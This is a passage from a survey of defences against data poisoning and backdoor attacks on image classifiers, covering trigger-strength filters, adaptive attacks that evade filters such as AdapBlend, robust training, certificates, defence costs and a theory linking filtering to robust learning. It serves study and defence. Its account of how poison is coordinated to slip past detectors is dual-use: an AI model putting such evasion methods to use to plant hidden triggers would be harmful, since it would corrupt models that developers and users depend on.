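For the yellow square, $g_\phi(0)$ is low, because a model trained without doctored signs has not learned to label them "speed limit". If the attack works, $g_\phi$ must be high once all the poison is present. Suppose it rises from −4 to 6 over 500 poisoned samples. The average gain is 0.02 per sample, so at some point one more sample must add at least that much. An effective trigger must therefore be fairly strong for at least one value of $k$.

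To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models per attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used the results to estimate how much each training picture raises or lowers the score of every other picture. Poisoned pictures raise one another's scores, so the method searches for a group whose members do this unusually strongly. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the group with the strongest mutual effect is exactly the poisoned set. Finding that group is intractable in general, so the method runs many approximate searches and deletes the pictures that turn up most often.

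Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks, half of them clean-label. To check the assumption, they used the true list of poisoned pictures to see whether the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. In seven attacks, a random poisoned picture had a higher value than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the remaining attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, the figure was 61%. The models were trained on half the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at pictures they knew to be poisoned, so a real defender would have had trouble making this correction.

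After filtering and retraining, the models correctly labelled 83% to 85% of test images carrying the trigger, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell from about 87% to between 83% and 85%. Jin's filter did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight settings. But in a clean-label attack with 10% poison, where the filter's assumption was most doubtful, the model correctly labelled 71% of triggered images with Jin's filter, compared with 85% with the new method.

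An attacker could still choose a trigger weaker than some natural feature, and the method might then delete harmless pictures containing that feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's. That answers the question of what counts as a backdoor, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the weaker trigger may still work well enough to make a car misread a stop sign.

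### Attackers who know the filter

Whatever score a defender uses to find anomalies, an adaptive attacker can look for harmful samples that score as normal. Koh and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers with five filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and directions of variance. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but attacks that took the filters into account did, while adding only 3% poisoned data. These attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

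Koh and colleagues explain that anomaly detectors are good at finding independent errors, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned samples so that each looks ordinary. They also found that poisoned samples didn't need to have a high loss, which is the sign that robust training with a trimmed loss relies on. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one sample can move the model, could make the model more vulnerable.

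These were availability attacks on simple models. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, did the same for backdoors in neural networks. They designed two attacks to keep poisoned samples from forming a separate group. One of these, AdapBlend, has since been used to test later defences. The table below gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled samples, in addition to the cover samples. The filter columns show the share of poison removed.

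| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary attacks | 54–98% | 0–100% | 96–100% | 1–8% |
| AdapBlend | 13% | 0% | 7% | 69% |
| Adaptive patch | 10% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Evading the filters made one of the attacks less effective. Without any defence, AdapBlend succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. The attacker also had to limit the amount of poison. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of mislabelled samples towards 1,000, the filters began to detect them again, because the network inevitably learned a strong response to the trigger.

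The adaptive attacks defeated the filters their designers had in mind, but a better filter could still find the poison. When Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisoned samples to draw the best possible boundary between them and clean ones, some difference remained. Three years later, the label check in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning* caught nearly all of AdapBlend's poison in one test.

It is unclear how often researchers run such tests. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Yet they write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested" against attackers who know them. The 58% may therefore include papers that only discuss such an attacker or test a mild version. Even if it doesn't, more than two in five papers leave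 out the attacker most likely to succeed.

### Attackers who know the training procedure

Robust training has no filtering threshold for an attacker to evade, but its procedure can be just as public. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, attacks were more successful against most of the methods when the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

Ordinary adversarial training alters each training image in the most harmful way within a limit $\epsilon$ and trains the model to label it correctly. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), which covers ways of altering data so that nobody can usefully train on them, describes a consensus that small changes can hardly harm such a model if $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the attacker's limit. If the attacker moves an image by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned version, so a model with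 a low loss everywhere within that distance must also have a low loss on the original. Experiments in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) seemed to support this. Several kinds of poison gradually stopped working as $\epsilon$ increased, although a large $\epsilon$ also reduced accuracy on clean data.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, found a counterexample in an attack that changes images so that different classes share features. On CIFAR-10, with the attacker and the defender each limited to changing each pixel by 8 steps out of 255, the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained model by 13.31%, about seven times as much as earlier attacks. Discarding 83% of the training data would have done the same damage. The simple argument above holds only if the model reaches a low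 loss on every altered version of an image, which is probably much harder when the classes overlap.

The attack by Wen and colleagues reduces general accuracy and doesn't plant a backdoor, so it can't be compared directly with the attacks on filters. Adversarial training is also vulnerable to attackers with other aims. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who wants the trained model to lose its resistance to altered inputs, and prove in a simple statistical setting that the usual $\epsilon$ is too small to prevent this. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a clean-label attack that controls an adversarially trained model's answer to one chosen input.

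None of these attacks targeted Geiping and colleagues' method, which simulates poisoning instead of altered inputs. That method withstood an attacker who had prepared for it, but it worked much less well against patch triggers, which its simulated changes matched poorly. Robust training, like a filter, can therefore fail when the attacker does something its designers didn't expect.

### Certificates and the attacker's budget

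A valid certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence. An attacker who knows DPA's hash, its random seeds and every vote still can't change a certified label within the budget, because the proof covers the most harmful choice of samples. Testing DPA against adaptive attackers is only necessary to find out what happens beyond the budget.

But the budget is itself an assumption about the attacker, and often a demanding one. Qi and colleagues' attacks used far more poisoned samples than DPA can certify against for most images in CIFAR-10. A developer who collects photographs from the web also has no obvious way to know how many came from one attacker. The budget also covers only certain kinds of change, so a certificate against label flips gives no protection from an attacker who can add a yellow square to images.

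### Hard to detect and hard to repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum think adaptive attacks seem more dangerous than they are because researchers usually test them against one defence at a time. A real defender can both look for a backdoor and try to repair the model. Adding more poison makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, and adding less does the reverse.

Their detector searches for a small pattern that changes the suspect model's predictions but not those of a repaired copy. It scores whole models, and they measure how often a poisoned model gets a higher score than a clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. With five poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a patch attack succeeded 69% of the time and the detector achieved 56% on this measure. With 20 images, the attack's success rate rose to 99% and the detector's result to 80%. Once the attack worked almost perfectly, though,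 adding more poison hardly made it easier to detect.

The repair method fine-tunes the model on trusted images so that its internal representation changes while its accuracy stays high. On CIFAR-10, 500 trusted images (1% of the training set) were enough to cut the success rate of six attacks to 4% or less, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the method needed about 31,000 images (2.5%) to cut all six to 5% or less. The six included Qi and colleagues' two attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks that had hidden nearly all their poison from SPECTRE had a success rate of about zero after repair, although Lukas and Kerschbaum used 50 poisoned images instead of 150. A backdoor that evades a filter may still not survive other defences.

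These figures measure only how often the repaired models gave the attacker's label, not how often they gave the true one. Lukas and Kerschbaum also defeated their own repair with two attacks. The first spread the trigger over several parts and still succeeded at least 35% of the time on both datasets, but it was easy to detect. The second succeeded at least 75% of the time and was hard to detect, with a detection score of 66% or less. It requires control over the training process, so an attacker who can only contribute data couldn't use it.

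The trade-off looks different for CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. With 1% trusted data, the method couldn't repair most backdoors without losing more than 2 points of accuracy, and removing them completely lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. The detector reliably recognised the poisoned models, but it doesn't identify the poisoned samples, so a developer wouldn't know which images to delete. Retraining CLIP also takes more than 10,000 GPU hours.

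## What do the two kinds of defence cost?

A filter can have good detection rates and still throw away mostly clean images. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and that a filter has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It removes 475 poisoned images and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned images in the data. Only 16% of what it removes is poison. In general, the poisoned share of the discarded images is

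$$\frac{e\,T}{e\,T + (1-e)\,F}$$

where $e$ is the poisoned share of the dataset, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the result falls below 2%. With 500, the false-positive rate would have to be under 1% for at least half of the discarded images to be poison.

On a dataset without any poison, the same filter would still flag and remove 2,500 images. That is so close to the 2,950 flagged in the poisoned dataset that the developer could hardly tell from the number alone whether anyone had attacked. The 25 poisoned images that the filter misses in the poisoned dataset may also be enough for the attack to succeed. In one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, a patch attack with 20 poisoned images succeeded 99% of the time.

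### Rare groups

Losing 5% of the clean images would do little harm if the filter picked them at random, but filters look for unusual samples, and a clean image can be unusual because it shows something rare. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for EPIC, which deletes samples with isolated gradients during training, on two image sets with known rare groups. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water, and its rarest group is water birds on land. In CelebA, a set of faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men.

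EPIC removed images from the rarest group at about the same rate as poisoned images, and images from the common groups at a much lower rate. To isolate the effect of these removals, the researchers also ran a version that could not delete images from rare groups. The table compares the model's accuracy on its worst group under the two versions.

| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, rare images protected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIC | Overall accuracy, protected / ordinary |
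|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% / 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% / 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% / 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% / 94.0% |

Each figure averages only three runs, and the Waterbirds results varied enough between runs that the smaller differences could be chance. The 14-point drop on CelebA is well outside that range. Overall accuracy didn't fall in that test, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the harm.

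A developer might try to repair the damage with a method that helps rare groups. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the training samples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that sees those samples more often. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it picked out 98% to 100% of the poison along with the rare images. On CelebA, this raised the attack success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when they kept the poison out of the repeated samples by hand. Combining such methods with EPIC didn't solve the problem, because settings that stopped the attack removed too many rare images, and settings that kept those images left enough poison for the rare-group method to amplify.

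They also prove, for a simplified task with two classes, that mislabelled poison made from the easiest group tends to have a higher loss than any legitimate group. A method that repeats high-loss samples will therefore repeat this poison too. The result also implies that a filter with a high enough loss threshold could catch the poison and spare the rare group. But the developer would still have to find that threshold, and the proof doesn't cover clean-label poison.

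Keeping every sample doesn't necessarily protect rare groups. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which can use medians or trimmed averages to limit the effect of unusual updates. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that these methods hurt rare groups as well. They expect less harm from defences that look for samples the network learns unusually fast, because rare images are slow to learn, but those defences tend to miss small amounts of poison.

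### Why robust training costs accuracy

After filtering, the developer can train the final model with the usual settings, which other people have spent years tuning for accuracy. Robust training changes those settings. Stronger augmentation makes every image harder to recognise, noise in the gradients makes what the network learns from each sample less precise, and unlearning pushes some weights away from values that fit the data. The developer loses accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the data. In the experiments by Borgnia and colleagues, the methods that best resisted an adaptive attacker lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points.

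Voting ensembles lose accuracy because each model trains on only a small part of the data. With the training set split into 50 parts, DPA reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same split would leave each model with about 25 images per class.

### Sixteen defences on the same terms

Researchers who introduce a defence usually test it on small datasets and choose its settings themselves. Abad and colleagues ran 16 published defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using the default settings in each defence's code. They trained four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, and used five attacks, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the data. They also ran the defences on clean data. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computation.

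The table gives some of their averages over attacks and networks. Trap and Replace lets the backdoor form in a small part of the network and then replaces that part. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor to counteract the attacker's. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and I-BAU repair a finished model with clean data. The last two columns give clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Defence | Type | CIFAR-100, no poison: accuracy | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison |
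|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Filter | 69.1% | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| Meta-Sift | Selects clean samples | 12.6% | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |
| CBD | Robust training | 44.1% | 46.4% / 13.2% | 30.5% / 58.9% |
| Trap and Replace | Robust training | 55.3% | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
| PDB | Robust training | 71.6% | 62.2% / 22.0% | No result |
| NAD | Repair | 68.3% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
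| I-BAU | Repair | 39.6% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |

Without poison or a defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. Spectral signatures therefore lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 data by about 11 points, and CBD lowered it by about 36. The attack causes some of the loss in the poisoned runs. BadNets alone, averaged over the poisoning rates, lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.9% to 68.5%.

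Only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet-1K. Models trained with it reached roughly 66% to 80% accuracy, depending on the network, with an average attack success rate of 1% or less. Yet on CIFAR-100 it produced nearly useless models, possibly because it supplies only a small set of clean images. Abad and colleagues stopped runs after 10 or 24 hours, which is probably too short to train the larger networks on ImageNet from scratch, so these may have started from existing weights. A few clean images per class can be enough to adjust a network that already recognises the classes, but not to train a new one. If so, the ImageNet result is weaker evidence of how well Meta-Sift would protect a model trained from scratch.

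Abad and colleagues write that spectral filtering often preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor working. Their averages support the claim about the backdoor better than the claim about accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after filtering was between 47% and 58% in the poisoned runs, and the attack success rate rose from 41% to 95% as the amount of poison increased. The method deletes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images from every class, a rule that suits datasets with few classes. If 1% of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 are poisoned, the rule calls for deleting 750 images per class, but a class has only 500 clean images, so applying it literally would empty every class except possibly the attacked one.

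On ImageNet-1K, robust training and repair often ruined the model's accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning had an accuracy of 69.7% on clean data but 0.2% or less with any amount of poison. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that inaccurate may be giving every image the same label. Its attack success rate would then be 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise, which would explain why NAD's attack success rate averaged exactly 50%.

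Abad and colleagues acknowledge that these results probably make some defences look worse than they are, because nobody tuned them for the new datasets. The averages leave out failed runs, so they don't all cover the same combinations of attack and network. Two of the five attacks hardly worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so small differences in the table mean little.

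### Low attack success with wrong labels

A low attack success rate can be misleading if a paper doesn't also report accuracy on ordinary images. The repair method I-BAU reduced the attack success rate on ImageNet-1K to 4.4%, but the model classified only 1.7% of ordinary images correctly, so it is unlikely to have labelled many triggered images correctly. Another repair method, AIBD, achieved an attack success rate of 0.0% on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poison, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 3.5%.

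Clean accuracy exposes the problem in these cases, but it can also look normal while the model mislabels triggered inputs. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues plotted attack success against clean accuracy for 16 defences and 12 attacks, and most defences seemed to do well on all four datasets. The many wrong labels on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet showed up only when they plotted robust accuracy instead.

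Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* that some defences recovered more true labels when 10% of the data was poisoned than when 5% was. With more poisoned samples, the backdoor is more distinct from what the network has learned about ordinary images, so some defences can separate the two more easily. But attacks succeeded more often against filters with fixed settings as the amount of poison grew, because the filters missed more poisoned samples.

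### Computing time

A filter that scores samples with a trained model needs two full training runs, one to find the poisoned samples and one to train the final model. If an ordinary run makes 100 passes through the data, as in the benchmark, the two runs make about 200. But the developer can reuse the cleaned data for any number of models, whereas they would have to repeat robust training for each one.

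Some robust training takes no more computation than ordinary training. In the settings that Wu and colleagues list, Anti-Backdoor Learning makes 20 passes over the data to isolate suspect samples, 60 over the rest and 20 over the isolated 1%, which is about as much work as 80 ordinary passes. Decoupling-based training makes 100 passes to learn features without labels, then goes through two more stages. Repairing a model by fine-tuning takes far less computation, since 100 passes over 5% of the data are equivalent to five over the whole set, but the model must already be trained.

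Training DPA's 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it, but every prediction then requires running 50 models instead of one. For a service that answers millions of requests, running the models could soon take more computation than training them did.

These counts leave out scoring, clustering and searching, which can take longer than training. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, PDB, AIBD and a filter based on clustering did not finish within 10 hours in some settings, and some runs on ImageNet-1K failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Only about 5% of the 183 papers they reviewed report how long the defence takes, so a developer often has to run a defence to find out.

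### Clean data and settings

Several repair methods in *BackdoorBench* receive 5% of the training set as trusted clean data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 64,000 for ImageNet-1K. A developer can't safely obtain such a set by sampling the training set at random. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of being entirely clean, and a sample of 1,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Somebody therefore has to check the images, and people miss most poison that leaves the label correct.

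*SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that avoids this requirement. It uses a small set of verified examples, some labelled clean and others poisoned, so poisoned images in the set provide useful evidence instead of contaminating it. Investigations of earlier attacks and inspections by experts produce examples of both kinds, but most defences use only the clean ones. However, the method needs some known poison, which a developer who has never detected an attack won't have.

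Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out that a small reference set drawn from the same source as the training data will contain few images of rare groups, so a filter that compares training images with it may flag images of those groups as poison. They suggest deliberately choosing a balanced set, which requires knowing the groups beforehand.

Both kinds of defence have settings that the developer must choose, such as a threshold, a share of samples to isolate or a limit on gradients. Researchers know the trigger, so they can try several values and keep the one that stops the attack. A real developer has no triggered images to test with and can measure only clean accuracy, which tends to favour a weak defence. Wu and colleagues write that most of these settings have no good rule for choosing a value, and that suitable values vary with the dataset, the network and the attack.

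A bad choice of settings can make a defence useless without warning. When Wu and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning against a label-consistent attack with 5% poison, the 500 samples it isolated were all clean, so it unlearned 500 good images and left the backdoor in place. With 10% poison and the same settings, all 500 were poisoned. Changing the network can have a similar effect. On a vision transformer, the method reduced the success of only one attack, and it ruined the model in that case.

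### Which defence is feasible

The choice often depends on what the developer controls. Someone who sends data to a company for training or fine-tuning can filter the data first but can't change how the company trains. Filtering still requires a model to score the samples, though a public image model may work if it suits the data. A developer who downloads a finished model can neither filter the data nor change the training, because the original training data are usually unavailable, and can only try to repair the model or check its inputs. In federated learning, the server never receives individual samples, so it has to limit the influence of suspicious updates.

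A developer who controls both the data and the training can choose a defence to suit the data. Filtering makes sense when clean samples are plentiful, the false-positive rate is low and several models will use the same dataset. If the data are scarce or contain important rare groups, it is safer to keep doubtful samples in some form, as decoupling-based training does. The developer then does not have to decide whether a sample is a rare stop sign or an attack, although training takes longer. Voting is the better choice if a guarantee matters more than accuracy and the attacker can plausibly change only a few samples.

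Filters also have the advantage of producing a list of suspect images. A developer who has to explain an incident to a customer or a regulator can look through the list, find out who uploaded the images and remove those people's other contributions. In the example at the start of this section, the list would contain 2,950 images, about five out of every six of them innocent, so it could narrow down an investigation but wouldn't be enough to accuse anyone. Anti-Backdoor Learning and decoupling-based training also mark suspects and could supply a similar list. Augmentation, DP-SGD and voting can't, so a developer who relies on them may stop an attack without learning that it happened.

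## Is learning in spite of the poison a different problem from filtering it?

Filtering and robust training differ in their assumptions and drawbacks, but they could still achieve the same result. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who can filter the data well enough can then learn a model that resists the backdoor, and anyone who can learn such a model can filter the data. How much this matters in practice depends on those conditions and on what counts as filtering.

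### Triggers and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum consider two classes and a true rule $h^*$ that gives every input its correct label. They represent a trigger as a patch function, which changes an input but not its true label, so that $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square on it is still a stop sign. The attacker patches inputs from one class, labels them as the other class, and adds them to the training set. The learner then chooses, from a fixed family of rules, one that makes as few errors as possible on the training data.

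A backdoor is possible only if the family contains rules that agree on all ordinary inputs but disagree on triggered ones. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the family contains a rule $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

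where the probability is over ordinary inputs. For backdoors, each set consists of the inputs of one class with an allowed patch applied. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if this capacity is at least 1 and can't if it is zero. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. Collecting more clean data doesn't help, because the number of poisoned samples that is enough for the attack doesn't depend on the number of clean ones.

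For linear rules, the capacity is at least $d - s$ when inputs have $d$ dimensions and the clean data vary in only $s$ of them. It is zero when the clean data fill a convex region of the whole space and triggered inputs must stay inside that region. A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so its capacity is presumably far above zero.

### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ and its true label is the sign of $x_1$. The clean samples are $(1, 0)$, labelled positive, and $(-1, 0)$, labelled negative. The trigger adds $(0, 3)$ to an input. The attacker applies it to the negative sample and puts the result, $(-1, 3)$, in the training set with a positive label.

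The learner can use any rule of the form $\text{sign}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$. The rule $\text{sign}(x_1 + x_2)$ fits all three samples, since the sums are 1, −1 and 2. It also contains the backdoor, because adding 3 to $x_2$ turns the negative input positive. The clean data vary in only one of the two dimensions, so the memorisation capacity is at least 1, and the attacker has used the other dimension.

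A learner who wants to resist triggers can minimise the robust loss instead of the ordinary number of errors:

$$L(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x, y) \in S} \ \max_{\text{patch}} \ \mathbb{1}\left[h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\right]$$

Here $S$ is the training set, and the maximum is over all allowed patches, including the one that changes nothing. A sample counts as an error if any allowed patch makes the rule predict a label other than the one given.

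Suppose the allowed patches are all possible shifts in $x_2$. If $w_2$ isn't zero, a large enough shift can reverse the rule's prediction on any input, so the robust loss is 1. The learner therefore has to set $w_2 = 0$, which leaves $\text{sign}(x_1)$, with a robust loss of 1/3, and its opposite, with 2/3. The learner chooses $\text{sign}(x_1)$. This also identifies the poisoned sample, $(-1, 3)$, because it is the only training sample the rule gets wrong.

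In the reverse direction, filtering does not guarantee a rule that ignores the trigger. If a filter deletes $(-1, 3)$, both $\text{sign}(x_1)$ and $\text{sign}(x_1 + x_2)$ fit the two remaining samples, and the second rule still responds to the trigger. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would arrive at the first rule, because neither remaining sample changes $w_2$. But a learner that only looks for a rule without errors could end up with either. In Manoj and Blum's theorems, the learner therefore still minimises the robust loss after filtering, whereas most of the filters in earlier sections are followed by ordinary training on the cleaned data.

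### Learn a robust model or reject the data

Manoj and Blum prove in Theorem 14 that a learner with enough clean samples can, with high probability, either learn a rule that resists the backdoor or recognise that the dataset is corrupt. The learner finds the rule with the lowest robust loss on the whole training set. It keeps the rule if that loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its target error, and otherwise rejects the dataset.

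The proof is by contradiction. If a rule has a low robust loss on the whole dataset, it also has a low one on the clean samples, because they make up most of the data. With enough samples, the loss is also low on new inputs, so the rule gives triggered inputs their true labels. But if the data contain a lot of poison, a low loss also requires the rule to fit the poisoned samples and give triggered inputs the attacker's label. No rule can do both, so the loss must be high.

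The learner may accept lightly poisoned data without finding any of the poison. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and 2% of the samples carry false labels, a rule that contradicts all of those labels can still pass the test. The resulting model resists the trigger, but the poison stays in the data.

### From a filter to a robust learner and back

Theorem 17 covers the step from filtering to robust learning. It applies when at most a third of the data is poisoned. The filter must keep at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the clean samples, and some rule must have a robust loss of roughly $\varepsilon$ or less on what remains. The construction is short:

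1. Run the filter on the training set.
2. Find the rule with the lowest robust loss on the remaining samples.

The filter keeps nearly all the clean samples, so a rule's robust loss on the samples that remain is close to its robust loss on new inputs. Any remaining poison can raise the measured loss, but the filter ensures that a rule with a low loss exists.

Theorem 18 covers the converse, for datasets that are at most one-sixth poison. It assumes a robust learner that works with twice the actual share of poison, and uses it to build a filter:

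1. Find the rule with the lowest robust loss on the whole dataset. If the loss is already below a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$, return the dataset unchanged and stop.
2. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
3. Run the robust learner separately on each half.
4. Use each of the two models to label the half it didn't train on, and mark every sample whose given label differs from the model's answer.
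5. Delete the marked samples and return the rest.

A robust model gives a triggered input its true label, and every poisoned sample carries the opposite label, so the model's predictions differ from the given labels on nearly all the poisoned samples. Swapping the halves means that no model is used to filter samples it was trained on. The learner needs the extra tolerance because a random half may contain more than its share of poison. Manoj and Blum regard the factor of two as a limitation of their analysis.

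In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, and a robust learner's models mislabel 2% of clean inputs and 2% of triggered ones. If the dataset fails the check in step 1, the two models together mark about 980 poisoned samples and 180 clean ones. Removing them leaves about 20 poisoned samples among 8,840, or 0.2%. The retraining test in activation clustering uses a similar idea.

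The word "filter" has an unusual meaning in these theorems. A filter succeeds if minimising the robust loss on the samples it returns produces a robust model. It doesn't have to find all the poison, and step 1 can return a dataset from which it has removed nothing. Part of the equivalence therefore comes from this definition. A developer who wants a list of suspect images, or who plans to retrain in the ordinary way, needs more than such a filter guarantees.

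Manoj and Blum conclude only that robust learners use filtering "at least indirectly" under their conditions. Manoj (2025) repeats that wording in a doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*.

The equivalence also mainly concerns how much data a learner needs. It extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for linear rules with some well-behaved sets of triggers but may be intractable for others. Manoj and Blum suggest that the most important open problem is to find tasks that allow both efficient filtering and efficient adversarial training. Problems that otherwise look alike can differ in computing time. For backdoors in finished models, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that efficient learning implies efficient detection but not the reverse.

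### A trial on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried the accept-or-reject procedure on MNIST with a small neural network. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner. They couldn't minimise the robust loss exactly, so they used adversarial training, which altered each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "X" stayed within the same limit. The table shows the results when the attacker's target label was the digit 0.

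| Poisoned share of training set | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust loss on training set, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Errors on unaltered training samples, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
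| Errors on clean test images, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The other nine target digits gave similar results. Attack success was at most 2% for poisoned shares up to 20%, and at most 6% at 30%. As the theory predicts, the robust loss on the training set rises with the amount of poison.

The training error rate is always two or three percentage points above the poisoned share, as we'd expect if the network disagreed with the labels of nearly all the poisoned samples and few of the clean ones. Deleting the samples it got wrong would probably have been a good filter. But Manoj and Blum didn't try this or report which samples the network got wrong, so the trial tests Theorem 14 but not the equivalence.

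A developer would also have trouble choosing the threshold for rejection. The robust loss was 13% with 5% poison and 9% with none, but a developer who has no clean data doesn't know the 9% figure. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can reach a low robust loss on its clean version. On a dataset where the loss is high even without poison, a high loss is weak evidence of poisoning.

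### When the learner expects the wrong triggers

The theorems assume that the learner knows which patches the attacker may use. Without that knowledge, the defence can fail. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the learner guards only against shifts of up to 1 in $x_2$, while the trigger still adds 3. The rule $\text{sign}(x_1 + 0.75\,x_2)$ then assigns all three training samples their given labels under every shift the learner considers. Its robust loss is zero, so the learner accepts the dataset, but the rule assigns the triggered input $(-1, 3)$ the attacker's label.

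Deep networks show the same weakness. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a model whose answers don't change within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an input can't respond to a trigger smaller than $\varepsilon$. It may still respond to larger triggers. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, altering the images in several ways during training. Against a small checkerboard patch, altering every pixel by up to 12 steps out of 255 left attack success at 100%. Raising the limit to 16 reduced attack success to nearly zero, but also lowered clean accuracy to about 70%. Slightly warping the images reduced attack success to 3% with 84% clean accuracy. Warping didn't work well against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but changing pixels by up to 4 steps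 reduced that attack's success from 98% to 5%.

Since a developer doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of change. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 97% to 2% and clean accuracy from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. The developer can guard against a wider set of triggers, but accuracy falls as the set widens. The developer also still has to guess which triggers to include, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' point that every defence needs assumptions about the attack.

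A suspect model may contain clues about its trigger. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that in a backdoored linear classifier, the small input change that most easily fools the model points partly along the trigger. In the two-dimensional example, the shortest way to reverse $\text{sign}(x_1 + x_2)$ is to move both coordinates equally, and about 71% of that move's length lies in the trigger's direction. The minimum share proven for the general case is lower, at most about 38%.

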